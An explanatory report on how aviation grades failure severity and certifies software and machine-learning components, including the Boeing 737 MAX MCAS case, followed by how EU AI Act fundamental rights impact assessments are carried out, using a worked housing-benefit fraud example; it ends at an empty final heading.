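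*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the method for large airliners. Manufacturers may propose other methods, but European regulators use the same grades and probabilities.

### Grading what could go wrong

The work starts early in the design with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems do, such as keeping the cabin pressurized or showing the pilots their altitude. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked incorrectly. Working incorrectly is often worse. If an altimeter goes blank, the pilots look at another one, but if it reads 300 metres too high, they may fly into a hill.

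Engineers grade the function before they look closely at the equipment that will perform it. They consider how a failure would affect the aircraft, the crew, the passengers and people on the ground, including in bad weather or on a long flight. They also consider combinations of failures, because several minor ones can be hazardous together.

| Grade | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
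| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as broken seat screens | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or passengers in distress and possibly injured | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
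| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A failure counts as catastrophic if it causes two or more deaths. More severe failures also require more thorough analysis. For a major failure, a manufacturer can often rely on the service record of similar equipment. For a hazardous or catastrophic failure, the manufacturer normally needs a detailed analysis with calculations, unless the system is very simple or closely matches an approved one.

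The FAA requires that catastrophic failures have a low probability and that no single failure can cause one, however rare the single failure is. The only exception is for single failures that any experienced engineer would agree will not happen, and manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for it. This is stricter than an ordinary severity-first rule, under which a very low likelihood can take a system out of the top tier.

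### Where "one in a billion" comes from

The figure of one in a billion dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. As the FAA recounts, British regulators estimated that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours and that about 10% of these came from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that severe accidents caused by systems should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Checking that total for every aircraft would have been impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

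(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The calculation starts from real accident data, but it assumes that an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures. An aircraft with 300 could meet the target for each one and still have three times the intended total risk.

Risks of one in a billion per flight hour also add up across a fleet. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, flies 90 million hours. A failure exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of happening in that time. With 100 such possible failures, the fleet should expect nine catastrophes. The FAA does not treat the figures as goals for accident rates or accept a calculation alone as proof. It keeps the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them, together with the ban on catastrophic single failures and engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe in service.

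### Why software gets a level instead of a probability

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail because pumps wear out, and manufacturers have records of thousands of them. Software instead fails when particular conditions expose a mistake that was there from the beginning, and every copy contains it.

Testing cannot show that the probability is low enough either. By the rule for clean records, showing that catastrophic errors occur less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of operation without such an error. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need about 1,000 years to accumulate those hours. Engineers also cannot test every combination of inputs and internal states in a complex system.

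The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and code. The more severe a failure would be, the more rigorous this work must be. For software, most companies follow DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA, published in Europe by EUROCAE as ED-12C. It has five levels, and Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, gives the number of objectives at each.

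| Software level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives increases most between levels D and C. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but four times as many must be checked independently, meaning by someone other than the author.

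They also have to test more thoroughly. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome.

A developer should meet every objective for the software's level, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. Excellent documentation therefore does not make up for missing tests, though it could under a points system like Canada's.

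Meeting all 71 objectives does not prove that software will fail less than once in a billion hours. The levels are based on the belief that more careful work leaves fewer dangerous mistakes. That is very plausible, and airliners' safety record is consistent with it, but nobody has measured how much safety the 71st objective adds.

### An automatic landing system

Suppose a manufacturer is designing a system that lands an airliner when fog hides the runway. A radio receiver works out where the aircraft is relative to the runway, and the autopilot steers accordingly. The engineers might grade three of its possible failures like this:

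| Failure | Result | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance stops, with a warning, at 300 metres | The pilots climb away and try again | Minor |
| Guidance stops, with a warning, just above the runway | The pilots have seconds to take over without seeing the ground | Hazardous |
| Guidance drifts sideways near the ground, with no warning | The aircraft lands beside the runway | Catastrophic |

The silent drift sets the strictest requirements. The manufacturer cannot use the rarity of fog to lower the estimated probability of this failure, because the FAA normally treats weather that an aircraft is designed for as certain. The system works only for the last few minutes of a flight, so the limit of one in a billion applies to each landing and the manufacturer cannot average the risk over a ten-hour flight.

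A single receiver will not do, since one failure could then cause a catastrophe. The manufacturer therefore installs two, and a comparator warns the pilots if they disagree. If each receiver has a one in 100,000 chance of giving wrong guidance during a landing, the chance that both do is:

(1 ÷ 100,000) × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 1 in 10 billion

That is ten times better than the limit, but only if the receivers fail independently. If one failure in 1,000 has a cause that affects both, such as a leak onto a shared power supply, the chance of a double failure rises to about one in 100 million, ten times worse than the limit. Engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for shared causes.

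The comparator can fail too, and nobody would notice until it was needed. If it fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics test it every 100 hours, the chance that it is broken on a given landing could be as high as one in 1,000. Either receiver could then mislead the autopilot unnoticed, and the chance that one of them fails this way is one in 50,000. The chance of both failures, comparator and receiver, is therefore up to one in 50 million, or 20 times the limit. If the system instead tests the comparator before every two-hour flight, the chance falls to about one in 2.5 billion.

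Redundancy can also lower the software's level. The receivers' software would need level A if a mistake in either one alone could cause the crash. SAE ARP4754, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, allows lower levels if two independent parts would both have to go wrong to cause it. The manufacturer can develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C. But the manufacturer gets no reduction if both receivers run the same program, because the same mistake would produce matching wrong answers and the comparator would find no difference.

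### Why learned components are hard to fit in

Now suppose the manufacturer replaces one receiver with an infrared camera and a neural network that finds the runway in the picture. This is a reasonable change because a camera and a radio receiver are unlikely to fail for the same reason. But the kind of evidence used to assure the receiver's software works poorly for the network.

With ordinary software, engineers write requirements for the aircraft, divide them into requirements for each system and program, and trace each piece of code to one of them. For a machine-learning model that recognises runways, developers collect examples instead of writing a complete description of what a runway looks like in rain, at dusk or under patchy snow, so many of the requirements exist only implicitly, in the data. EASA (2026) makes this point in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities,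 and adds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. If the training pictures include few snowy runways, inspecting the code will not reveal the gap.

Code coverage also becomes nearly meaningless. The program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies inputs by stored numbers, adds them up and repeats. The developers could therefore run almost every line with a single photograph of a runway on a sunny day, without testing the network on other runways or in other weather.

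The remaining option is to test the network on many landings. To support an error rate below one in 100,000, the developers would need about 300,000 landings without an error. That might be feasible with recordings and simulation, provided the landings differ from one another. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second for the last minute of an approach produces 1,800 pictures, but they all show one runway in one kind of weather. To support an error rate below one in a billion, they would need about three billion landings, so they still need an independent check on the network.

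EASA adds "learning assurance" to the usual work on software. Developers define the conditions in which the system may operate, show that their data represent those conditions, control how they select and label the data, and test whether the model still works on new and slightly altered inputs. MLEAP, an EASA research project, has studied methods for this, but they are much less settled than those for ordinary code. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

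### Adding the AI's authority to the scale

EASA also grades AI by its role in relation to people. Its scale has four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorting old engine data for an archive |
| 1 | Helps people get information, analyse it or decide | Suggesting airports for a diversion |
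| 2 | Works with people and takes some decisions or actions under their oversight | Flying a new route while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Flying a cargo drone with nobody watching |

EASA wants the amount of assurance to reflect both the safety risk and how far people rely on the AI, so the AI level is used alongside the failure grade. A Level 1 system that advises pilots during an engine fire can contribute to a catastrophe, unlike a Level 3 system that dims the cabin lights. EASA applies the same reasoning to tools that companies use on the ground. If engineers independently check everything a tool produces, the tool may need no approval of its own.

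Using both scales makes sense because people can catch an advisory system's mistake before it has any effect. But a manufacturer could reduce the required work twice by relying on the same pilot. The functional hazard assessment already allows a milder grade if the crew can recognise and correct a failure, and the manufacturer could then also assign a lower AI level because a pilot supervises the system.

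The distinction between levels also depends on what people do in practice. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes an assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options. Kairós says the pilot remains the decision-maker. That may well be true on a quiet flight, but in an emergency a tired crew might accept the first option on the screen, which would give the assistant more influence than its level suggests. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

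### Rules still in progress

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aircraft through aviation law. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Level 1 and 2 AI and systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal would initially limit how critical an AI function may be and would bar safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service.

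Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, AVweb reported. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Level 3 is further off. EASA (2026) released draft guidance on it in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

Manufacturers also need a detailed engineering standard that does for learned components what DO-178C does for code. In 2019, SAE International, which publishes the ARP guidelines, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to develop one. The committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), sets out what the standard would need to cover. In August 2025, the committee hoped to publish the standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, in June 2026, according to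 its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released that month, still lists it as under development. A companion document on reinforcement learning has a target date of June 2027, according to the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

The US FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes AI that has finished learning before use from AI that keeps learning in service. Weitering (2024) notes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the FAA gives no dates for its milestones, whereas EASA expects in its own roadmap that fully autonomous commercial airliners will arrive around 2050.

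A company designing a learned component has a mature method for deciding how safe it must be, but only draft methods for showing that it is that safe. For now, the sensible choice is probably to use such components where a failure would be classed as minor or major, or to pair them with a conventional system that can overrule them.

### EASA's ethics-based assessment

Aviation safety assessment has not traditionally covered rights harms. EASA's framework adds an ethics-based assessment, which covers fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence. Its objectives, according to EASA slides, include not creating or reinforcing unfair bias in data or trained models. For Level 2 systems, organisations must also ensure that the AI does not foster attachment or addictive behaviour, manipulate its users, or have socially unacceptable characteristics.

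Suppose an airline installs a camera that warns when a pilot seems sleepy. A false alarm is a nuisance, so safety engineers might grade it minor. If the camera gives more false alarms for pilots with narrow eyes, the ethics assessment should identify this as bias. It should also raise the question of whether the airline may keep the recordings and use them in a pilot's performance review.

The ethics objectives are harder to apply than the safety ones because they have no equivalent of the failure grades. An engineer knows that a hazardous failure is allowed about once in 10 million hours, but the airline has no such limit for differences in false alarms or for how intrusive monitoring can be.

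EASA has also surveyed aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*. About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use, as Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reports. The survey helps show where professionals expect trouble, but it did not measure what passengers think.

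### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS used no machine learning and did what its designers had specified, but they had underestimated what would happen if it acted on a false reading.

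Boeing had graded unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019. The grade made a large difference to what the company had to do. This is how the two grades compare in the FAA's current guidance:

| | Major | Catastrophic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability per flight hour | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in a billion |
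| May a single failure cause it? | Yes | No |
| Usual analysis | Service record or a qualitative assessment can be enough | Detailed, usually with calculations |

MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If Boeing had graded an MCAS failure as catastrophic, that design would have broken the rule that no single failure may have catastrophic effects.

The milder grade depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and counteract it with familiar controls. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by making MCAS activate, but the NTSB found that the tests did not reproduce a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what was wrong amid these alerts, and before the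 first crash their manuals did not explain MCAS. In 2020, a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator years earlier and had called the result catastrophic.

MCAS also became more powerful during development. Boeing first designed it for steep turns at high speed, where it could move the aircraft's horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. It activated only when the nose was high and the turning force was strong. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the turning-force condition and raised the limit about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots corrected it, and it did so more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

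Boeing kept the grade at major. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. Some FAA flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. A panel of international aviation authorities had concluded in 2019 that Boeing did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents it submitted.

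The wrong grade was one of several causes. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and they criticised the airline's maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. But a grade of catastrophic should have led to a design that could tolerate all of these problems, because the grade is meant to keep one fault from destroying an aircraft.

After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly, and the FAA did so in its 2024 guidance. Manufacturers should now also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. A remaining weakness is that the analysis may assume pilots respond correctly if a warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, because the FAA does not think anyone can usefully calculate the probability of crew error. How sound that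 assumption is depends on how realistic the tests are.

### What carries over to other AI systems

Some of the method works well outside aviation. A hospital can ask what happens if the tool that ranks its emergency patients stops working or ranks them wrongly. If the tool stops, nurses sort the patients themselves, but they may not notice a wrong ranking in time. The hospital should therefore base the amount of evidence it demands on the risk of a wrong ranking, even if stoppages are more common.

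A benefits agency could also apply the ban on single failures by requiring a second, independent check to agree before the system's output can stop someone's payments. A caseworker who sees only the system's score is not an independent check, just as two receivers with the same program are not independent of each other.

Organisations can also learn from MCAS to reassess a system whenever its authority grows. If an office agent only drafts emails, its worst failure is mild. Once it can send them, delete files and make payments, its old grade no longer applies, even if the model is the same. Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer must at least assess how any modification affects the existing safety assessment. Most deployers would have the resources for a short check of this kind.

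Other parts are much harder to transfer. An airliner's list of functions is long but finite, and it changes slowly. A general-purpose assistant has no such list, so its deployer can grade only the uses it already knows about.

Aviation's numbers also depend on shared records of accidents and component failures. British regulators could derive the Concorde target because they knew how often airliners crashed. No comparable figure exists for how often benefits agencies wrongly refuse claims, partly because many people affected never appeal. An agency could still choose a target of one wrongful refusal in 100,000, but it would struggle to justify that number or tell whether it had met it.

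Regulators must also approve a new airliner before it carries passengers, and they can ground it afterwards, as they did with the 737 MAX. Pilots train regularly for failures in simulators, while few officials who supervise an AI system have ever practised noticing that it is wrong. Even with all these advantages, an aviation regulator missed the large change to MCAS, so a small authority that reviews hundreds of unfamiliar AI systems should expect to miss more.

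Everyone aboard an aircraft shares the same flight, so the probability of failure per flight hour describes each passenger's risk fairly well. But the average error rate of a benefits system may not describe each claimant's risk, because the errors can fall mostly on one group.

A functional hazard assessment covers only failures, so its biggest limit is that it misses harm from systems that work as designed. An engineer using it to assess a face-recognition gate at an airport would ask what happens if the gate breaks or misidentifies someone, but the method wouldn't lead the engineer to ask whether the airport should be scanning faces at all.

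## How a fundamental rights impact assessment is carried out

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) can find harms that a failure analysis misses, because assessors start with the people a system affects and the rights they could lose. The EU's AI Act will require certain deployers to carry one out from 2 December 2027. Article 27 of the Act lists what the assessment must contain but gives no method for judging how serious a risk is, so legal scholars and regulators have developed their own methods.

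### Which deployers have to do it

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, an unofficial copy of the provision, deployers must do the assessment before they put a high-risk system into use. The duty applies to:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
- any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance

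The first two groups must assess the uses listed in Annex III, except those in critical infrastructure. High-risk products that are not on that list are exempt.

A city council that ranks job applicants with AI therefore has to assess the effects on their rights, while a private recruitment platform that ranks two million people with the same software does not. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer group CECU, criticises this limited scope. Public bodies should arguably meet a higher standard, because people claiming benefits cannot go to a different welfare office. But job applicants also have little choice if most employers in their trade use the same platform.

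### What the assessment must contain

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 20,000 people and wants an AI system to flag payments that may be fraudulent. The city would suspend each flagged payment while it investigates. Article 27 requires the city's impact assessment to include six elements.

| Required element | What the city might write |
| --- | --- |
| The process in which it will use the system | The system flags payments, and the benefits office suspends them and investigates |
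| How long and how often it will use the system | Two years, with a run every month |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Recipients, and the children and other relatives who live with them |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Families lose their rent money by mistake, and the system wrongly flags people born abroad more often |
| How people will oversee the system | A caseworker investigates every flag |
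| What it will do if a risk materialises, including internal governance and complaints | Back payments, an urgent complaints line and a manager responsible for both |

The city could complete this table without stating how likely or how severe any of the harms are. The list also omits a judgement on whether the system is necessary, which the GDPR requires in a data protection impact assessment. The last element covers what happens after something has gone wrong, and human oversight is the only entry on preventing it. A careful deployer will add these missing points, because it could otherwise fill in every row and learn very little.

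The duty applies to the first use of a system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a law firm's copy of the text. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. This saves work, but "similar" is open to interpretation. If the city later uses the system for disability benefit, the software and process may be the same, but more recipients will be too ill to complain about a mistake.

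Deployers must update the information if any of the six elements changes. They must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The 2024 text, reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, allows an exemption from this notification. The exemption covers cases where an authority has, for exceptional reasons such as public security, let a system onto the market without the usual conformity assessment.

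### Using an existing data protection assessment

Most deployers with a system on the list will also process personal data, and many will already have a data protection impact assessment. Under the 2024 text, if that assessment meets one of Article 27's obligations, the FRIA complements it. The city, for example, can reuse the assessment's description of the process and concentrate on what the assessment left out.

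The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero argues in his guide to fundamental rights impact assessments, written for the European Commission's research department, that organisations doing data protection assessments pay little attention to other rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports his further objection that such an assessment justifies the final decision in data protection terms, which hides the reasoning about everything else. For example, the city's data protection officer might record a family's lost rent as a consequence of inaccurate data and propose better data checks, while a housing lawyer would ask why the city stops the rent before it has finished investigating.

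Some organisations combine the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments in one form. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a network of Catalan data protection officers, begins with a shared description of the project, the data and the AI system, and includes an early question about whether a less intrusive method could achieve the same results. The data protection part then takes up about 40 of the 64 pages, and the rights part takes up five. The rights part involves more work than its length suggests, because it consists mainly of rating tables that the team reuses for each right. But it comes near the end of the form, when a tired team may not give it much attention.

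### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026, the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to fill in. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The questions follow the structure of the list in Article 27. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers must do an assessment, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations.

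Anyone can comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also wants deployers to try it on one of their own systems, and deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. If too many applied, the office may select a balanced mix of uses, organisation sizes and countries. The Commission will offer an online version once it has adopted the template.

Every deployer under Article 27 will have to use this form, so its wording will probably influence assessments more than any academic method. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) discusses the limits of questionnaires for measuring risk and proposes rating tables for the analysis itself. A deployer can use such tables to work out its answers and then enter them in the official form.

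### Describing the system and choosing the rights

Mantelero's method is one of the more developed, and two public bodies have adopted versions of it. One is the Commission's research department. Its guide, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), is for applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and for the ethics experts who review their projects. The guide is advice, not official EU guidance. Although it is dated May 2026, Rijo notes that it cites only the 2024 version of the AI Act.

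The other is the Catalan Data Protection Authority, APDCAT. Its model consists of a method, a template and worked cases, according to its award application (APDCAT, 2025). In October 2026 it released free software that takes users through the method in six steps (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The program runs on the user's computer and produces a report in PDF or Word.

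A team first describes the system and the setting in which people will use it. In the Catalan program, the team enters details such as the system's owner and the AI models it contains, then answers six questions about the system. Next, the team selects the rights the system could affect.

This selection keeps the work manageable. The Commission guide gives examples of how AI can affect rights under 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A team that rated all 35 on four indicators, before and after safeguards, would make 280 judgements (35 × 4 × 2), compared with 40 if it rated only five rights.

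A team can also make its worst mistake when selecting rights, because a right that it leaves out gets no rating and no safeguards. The city would surely consider data protection and equal treatment, but it might overlook the right to social assistance, since the system is supposed to stop fraud and does not decide who is entitled to benefits. A family whose payment stops still loses its assistance, even if the city treats the decision as a fraud measure.

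### Rating each right

For each selected right, the team rates four indicators as low, medium, high or very high.

| Indicator | What the team judges | Low | Very high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | How likely the harm is | Improbable | Highly likely |
| Exposure | How much of the affected group it could reach | Few people | Almost everyone |
| Gravity | How serious it is for those people | Minor | Serious, possibly irreversible |
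| Effort | How hard it is to overcome the harm and reverse its effects | Easy, such as correcting a record | Possibly impossible |

The team combines probability and exposure into a likelihood rating, and gravity and effort into a severity rating. It then combines likelihood and severity into an overall rating for that right. It looks up each of these ratings in a four-by-four table.

Three of the indicators closely match the UN's criteria of scale, scope and irremediability, but Mantelero counts the number of people affected under likelihood, whereas the UN counts it as part of severity. A harm that could ruin a few people's lives therefore gets a lower likelihood, which can lower its overall rating.

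The estimate of exposure depends on how the team defines the affected group. Suppose the city tests its system on old cases and expects 1,000 flags a year, of which 600 would be wrong. That is 3% of the 20,000 recipients, so exposure looks low. But if 300 of those wrong flags fall on the 1,500 recipients born abroad, the system wrongly flags 20% of that group and 1.6% of everyone else. For the right to equal treatment, the relevant group is the recipients born abroad.

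The city also needs a table for looking up the overall ratings. This one is invented, and is strict about severe harms:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity | Very high severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Low likelihood** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **Medium likelihood** | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| **High likelihood** | Medium | Medium | High | Very high |
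| **Very high likelihood** | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |

The city's team might then rate three rights as follows:

| Right | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort | Severity | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social assistance | High | Low | Medium | Very high | High | Very high | Very high |
| Equal treatment | Very high | Medium | High | High | High | High | High |
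| Data protection | Very high | Very high | Very high | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Data protection gets the highest likelihood because the system processes every recipient's data each month, even if it makes no mistakes. The severity is low because the city already holds the data and uses it for little else. Another team could reasonably rate the severity higher, for example because recipients never expected the city to use their data to look for fraud. The table makes it easy to see which rating is in dispute.

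### Adding safeguards and rating again

The team next looks for safeguards that would reduce the risks, then rates the risk to each right again with those safeguards in place. This second rating is the residual risk.

The city could first keep paying people until a caseworker has confirmed fraud. Wrongly stopped payments become much rarer, so the likelihood of harm to social assistance falls to low. The severity is still very high for any family that loses its rent money, so the overall rating falls only to high. If the city also promises an emergency payment within two days of a complaint, a mistake becomes less serious and easier to reverse. Severity then falls to medium, which lowers the overall rating to medium.

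These measures do little for equal treatment. The city would still wrongly investigate people born abroad about 12 times as often as others, so the team keeps that rating at high. To lower it, the city has to find out which data cause the difference and retrain or replace the system.

To check for this gap, the city needs to know which recipients were born abroad, and it may never have recorded that. Asking all 20,000 recipients would make the interference with their privacy more serious. If this raises severity to medium, the rating for data protection rises from medium to high. The city could instead ask a sample of 2,000 recipients. It would expect about 150 of them to have been born abroad and about 30 of those to be wrongly flagged, which is enough to detect a gap this large. Only a tenth of recipients would be asked, so the rating for data protection could stay at medium.

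### Why each right keeps its own rating

Mantelero's method has no overall score for the system, because a single total could hide a severe effect on one right, as it can in Canada's questionnaire.

An average would also be easy to manipulate. If the city numbers the four levels from 1 to 4, its three initial ratings are 4, 3 and 2. Their average is 3, or "high", which already hides the very high rating for social assistance. If the team then assesses two more rights that the system barely affects, such as freedom of expression and the right to education, the average falls to (4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 2.2, close to "medium", even though no one is any safer.

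Other methods use numbers. FRIAct, which MediaLaws (2025) describes, combines a questionnaire with a matrix of severity and probability to calculate a score for each right. Like Mantelero's method, it keeps the rights separate, and it differs mainly in giving each a number instead of a word. Numbers make small improvements visible. If the city halved its wrong flags from 600 to 300, its four-level ratings might all stay the same, and managers could conclude that the work had achieved nothing.

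But a score of 7.4 for equal treatment would look more exact than the judgements behind it, and someone would eventually add it to the score for privacy. It is probably better to keep the words and write the measured figures next to them. "High, with 20% of recipients born abroad wrongly flagged" is more informative than a word or a score alone, and the city can check next year whether the 20% has fallen.

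The four levels also have a small practical advantage. A team that cannot agree has no middle level to settle on, as it would on a five-level scale, so it has to decide whether a risk belongs in the upper or the lower half.

### Varying the depth within an assessment

Article 27 has no tiers of its own, so a village that uses AI to help assess a few dozen benefit claims has to provide the same six elements as a national welfare agency. A team can still examine some rights in more depth than others, spending an afternoon on a minor effect and several weeks on a severe one.

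HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. Assessors first analyse the context: what the system is for, how its developers built it, and where and on whom an organisation will use it. They then decide how much more work is needed. A system with little potential for harm may need nothing more. For a riskier one, the organisation consults the people affected, examines the likely harms in detail and writes a plan to reduce them.

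The context analysis suits systems whose risks come mostly from where they are used. For example, a program that translates letters poses little risk in a museum, but in an asylum office a mistranslated date could make an applicant look dishonest. If assessors looked only at the software, they would examine both uses equally closely.

Mantelero supports assessing rights in context but criticises the scoring in an earlier draft of HUDERIA from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. Because the disagreement is about measurement, an organisation could still use HUDERIA's context analysis to decide how much to study and Mantelero's four levels to record what it finds.

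### Studying only what the screening flags

A gate-based method is more selective, since an issue gets detailed study only if it passes a screening stage. Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *HH4AI*, a paper by researchers at the University of Milan and the consultancy Deloitte, propose one with three phases:

1. The organisation describes the system, including its field of use and its stage of development. These answers remove checklist questions that do not apply.
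2. Staff answer the remaining questions in their own areas of expertise. Each question belongs to a criterion, such as data governance, human oversight or fairness, which in turn relates to particular rights.
3. For each criterion that seems highly relevant, the responsible staff examine specific scenarios. They consider the effect on individuals and on society, how long it would last, and how hard it would be to reverse. They then grade each scenario as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant.

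For scenarios in the first two grades, the staff propose a remedy and name someone responsible for it. The grading dimensions do not include likelihood, so this method is closer to a pure severity scale than Mantelero's.

Ceravolo and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented hospital chatbot that collects patients' symptoms and writes reports for medical staff. The checklist shows that staff have no formal way to review or override the chatbot's recommendations, and that it has few accessibility features. The assessment therefore examines human oversight and fairness in detail, but not data governance, because the hospital already has policies for limiting the personal data it uses and for checking outside sources.

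The saving is real, but the example shows how a gate can go wrong. The chatbot handles health data, one of the most sensitive kinds, yet the gate removes data governance from the assessment because safeguards exist on paper, though nobody has yet tested whether they work. It would be safer to base the gate on how much harm the system could do without safeguards, as medical device regulators recommend when choosing a category.

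Ceravolo and colleagues also describe the system inconsistently. They write that the chatbot uses large language models, which generate text, but then remove the requirements for generative AI on the grounds that the system has no such functions. This may be just a slip in an illustration, but a hospital could easily make the same mistake and would then never see the questions about invented symptoms in a patient's report.

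The method also has a weak rule near the end, which lets the organisation stop analysing a criterion if staff grade most of its scenarios as irrelevant. Taken literally, this rule has the same problem as averaging, because nine irrelevant scenarios could lead the organisation to overlook a tenth in which the chatbot leaves out a patient's chest pain.

Gates are still worth using, since few organisations can study every issue. An organisation could make them safer by having someone outside the project check every answer that closes a gate. It could also study a few of the issues screened out, picked at random, to see how often the screening misses something important.

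### Consulting the people affected

Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, only suggests involving stakeholders. *Proposing PaFRIA* points this out and sets out a participatory process for deployers. CECU criticises the lack of procedural safeguards and calls for people to take an active part in assessments and influence the results.

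People affected by a decision often know things the team does not. A benefits officer might think a two-week suspension is minor, but a recipient could explain that their landlord charges a late fee after five days and starts eviction proceedings after ten. In Mantelero's terms, this information would change the ratings for both gravity and effort.

Consultation can reasonably increase with the possible harm. For a system that sorts incoming letters by department, a conversation with an advice charity may be enough. For the housing benefit system, the city should interview recipients while it can still change the design, consult them again about the proposed safeguards, and publish what it changed as a result. It should also pay them for their time. Consultation is a burden for people with little money and several agencies to deal with, so asking everyone about every minor system would be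 inconsiderate and expensive.

The city's choice of interviewees matters at least as much as their number. A random sample of 30 recipients would include, on average, two or three people born abroad, and would have about a 10% chance of including none. The system treats these people worst, so the city should seek them out, with interpreters where necessary. Organisations that represent them can help, especially with people who are afraid to criticise the office that pays their rent.

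### What the evidence shows so far

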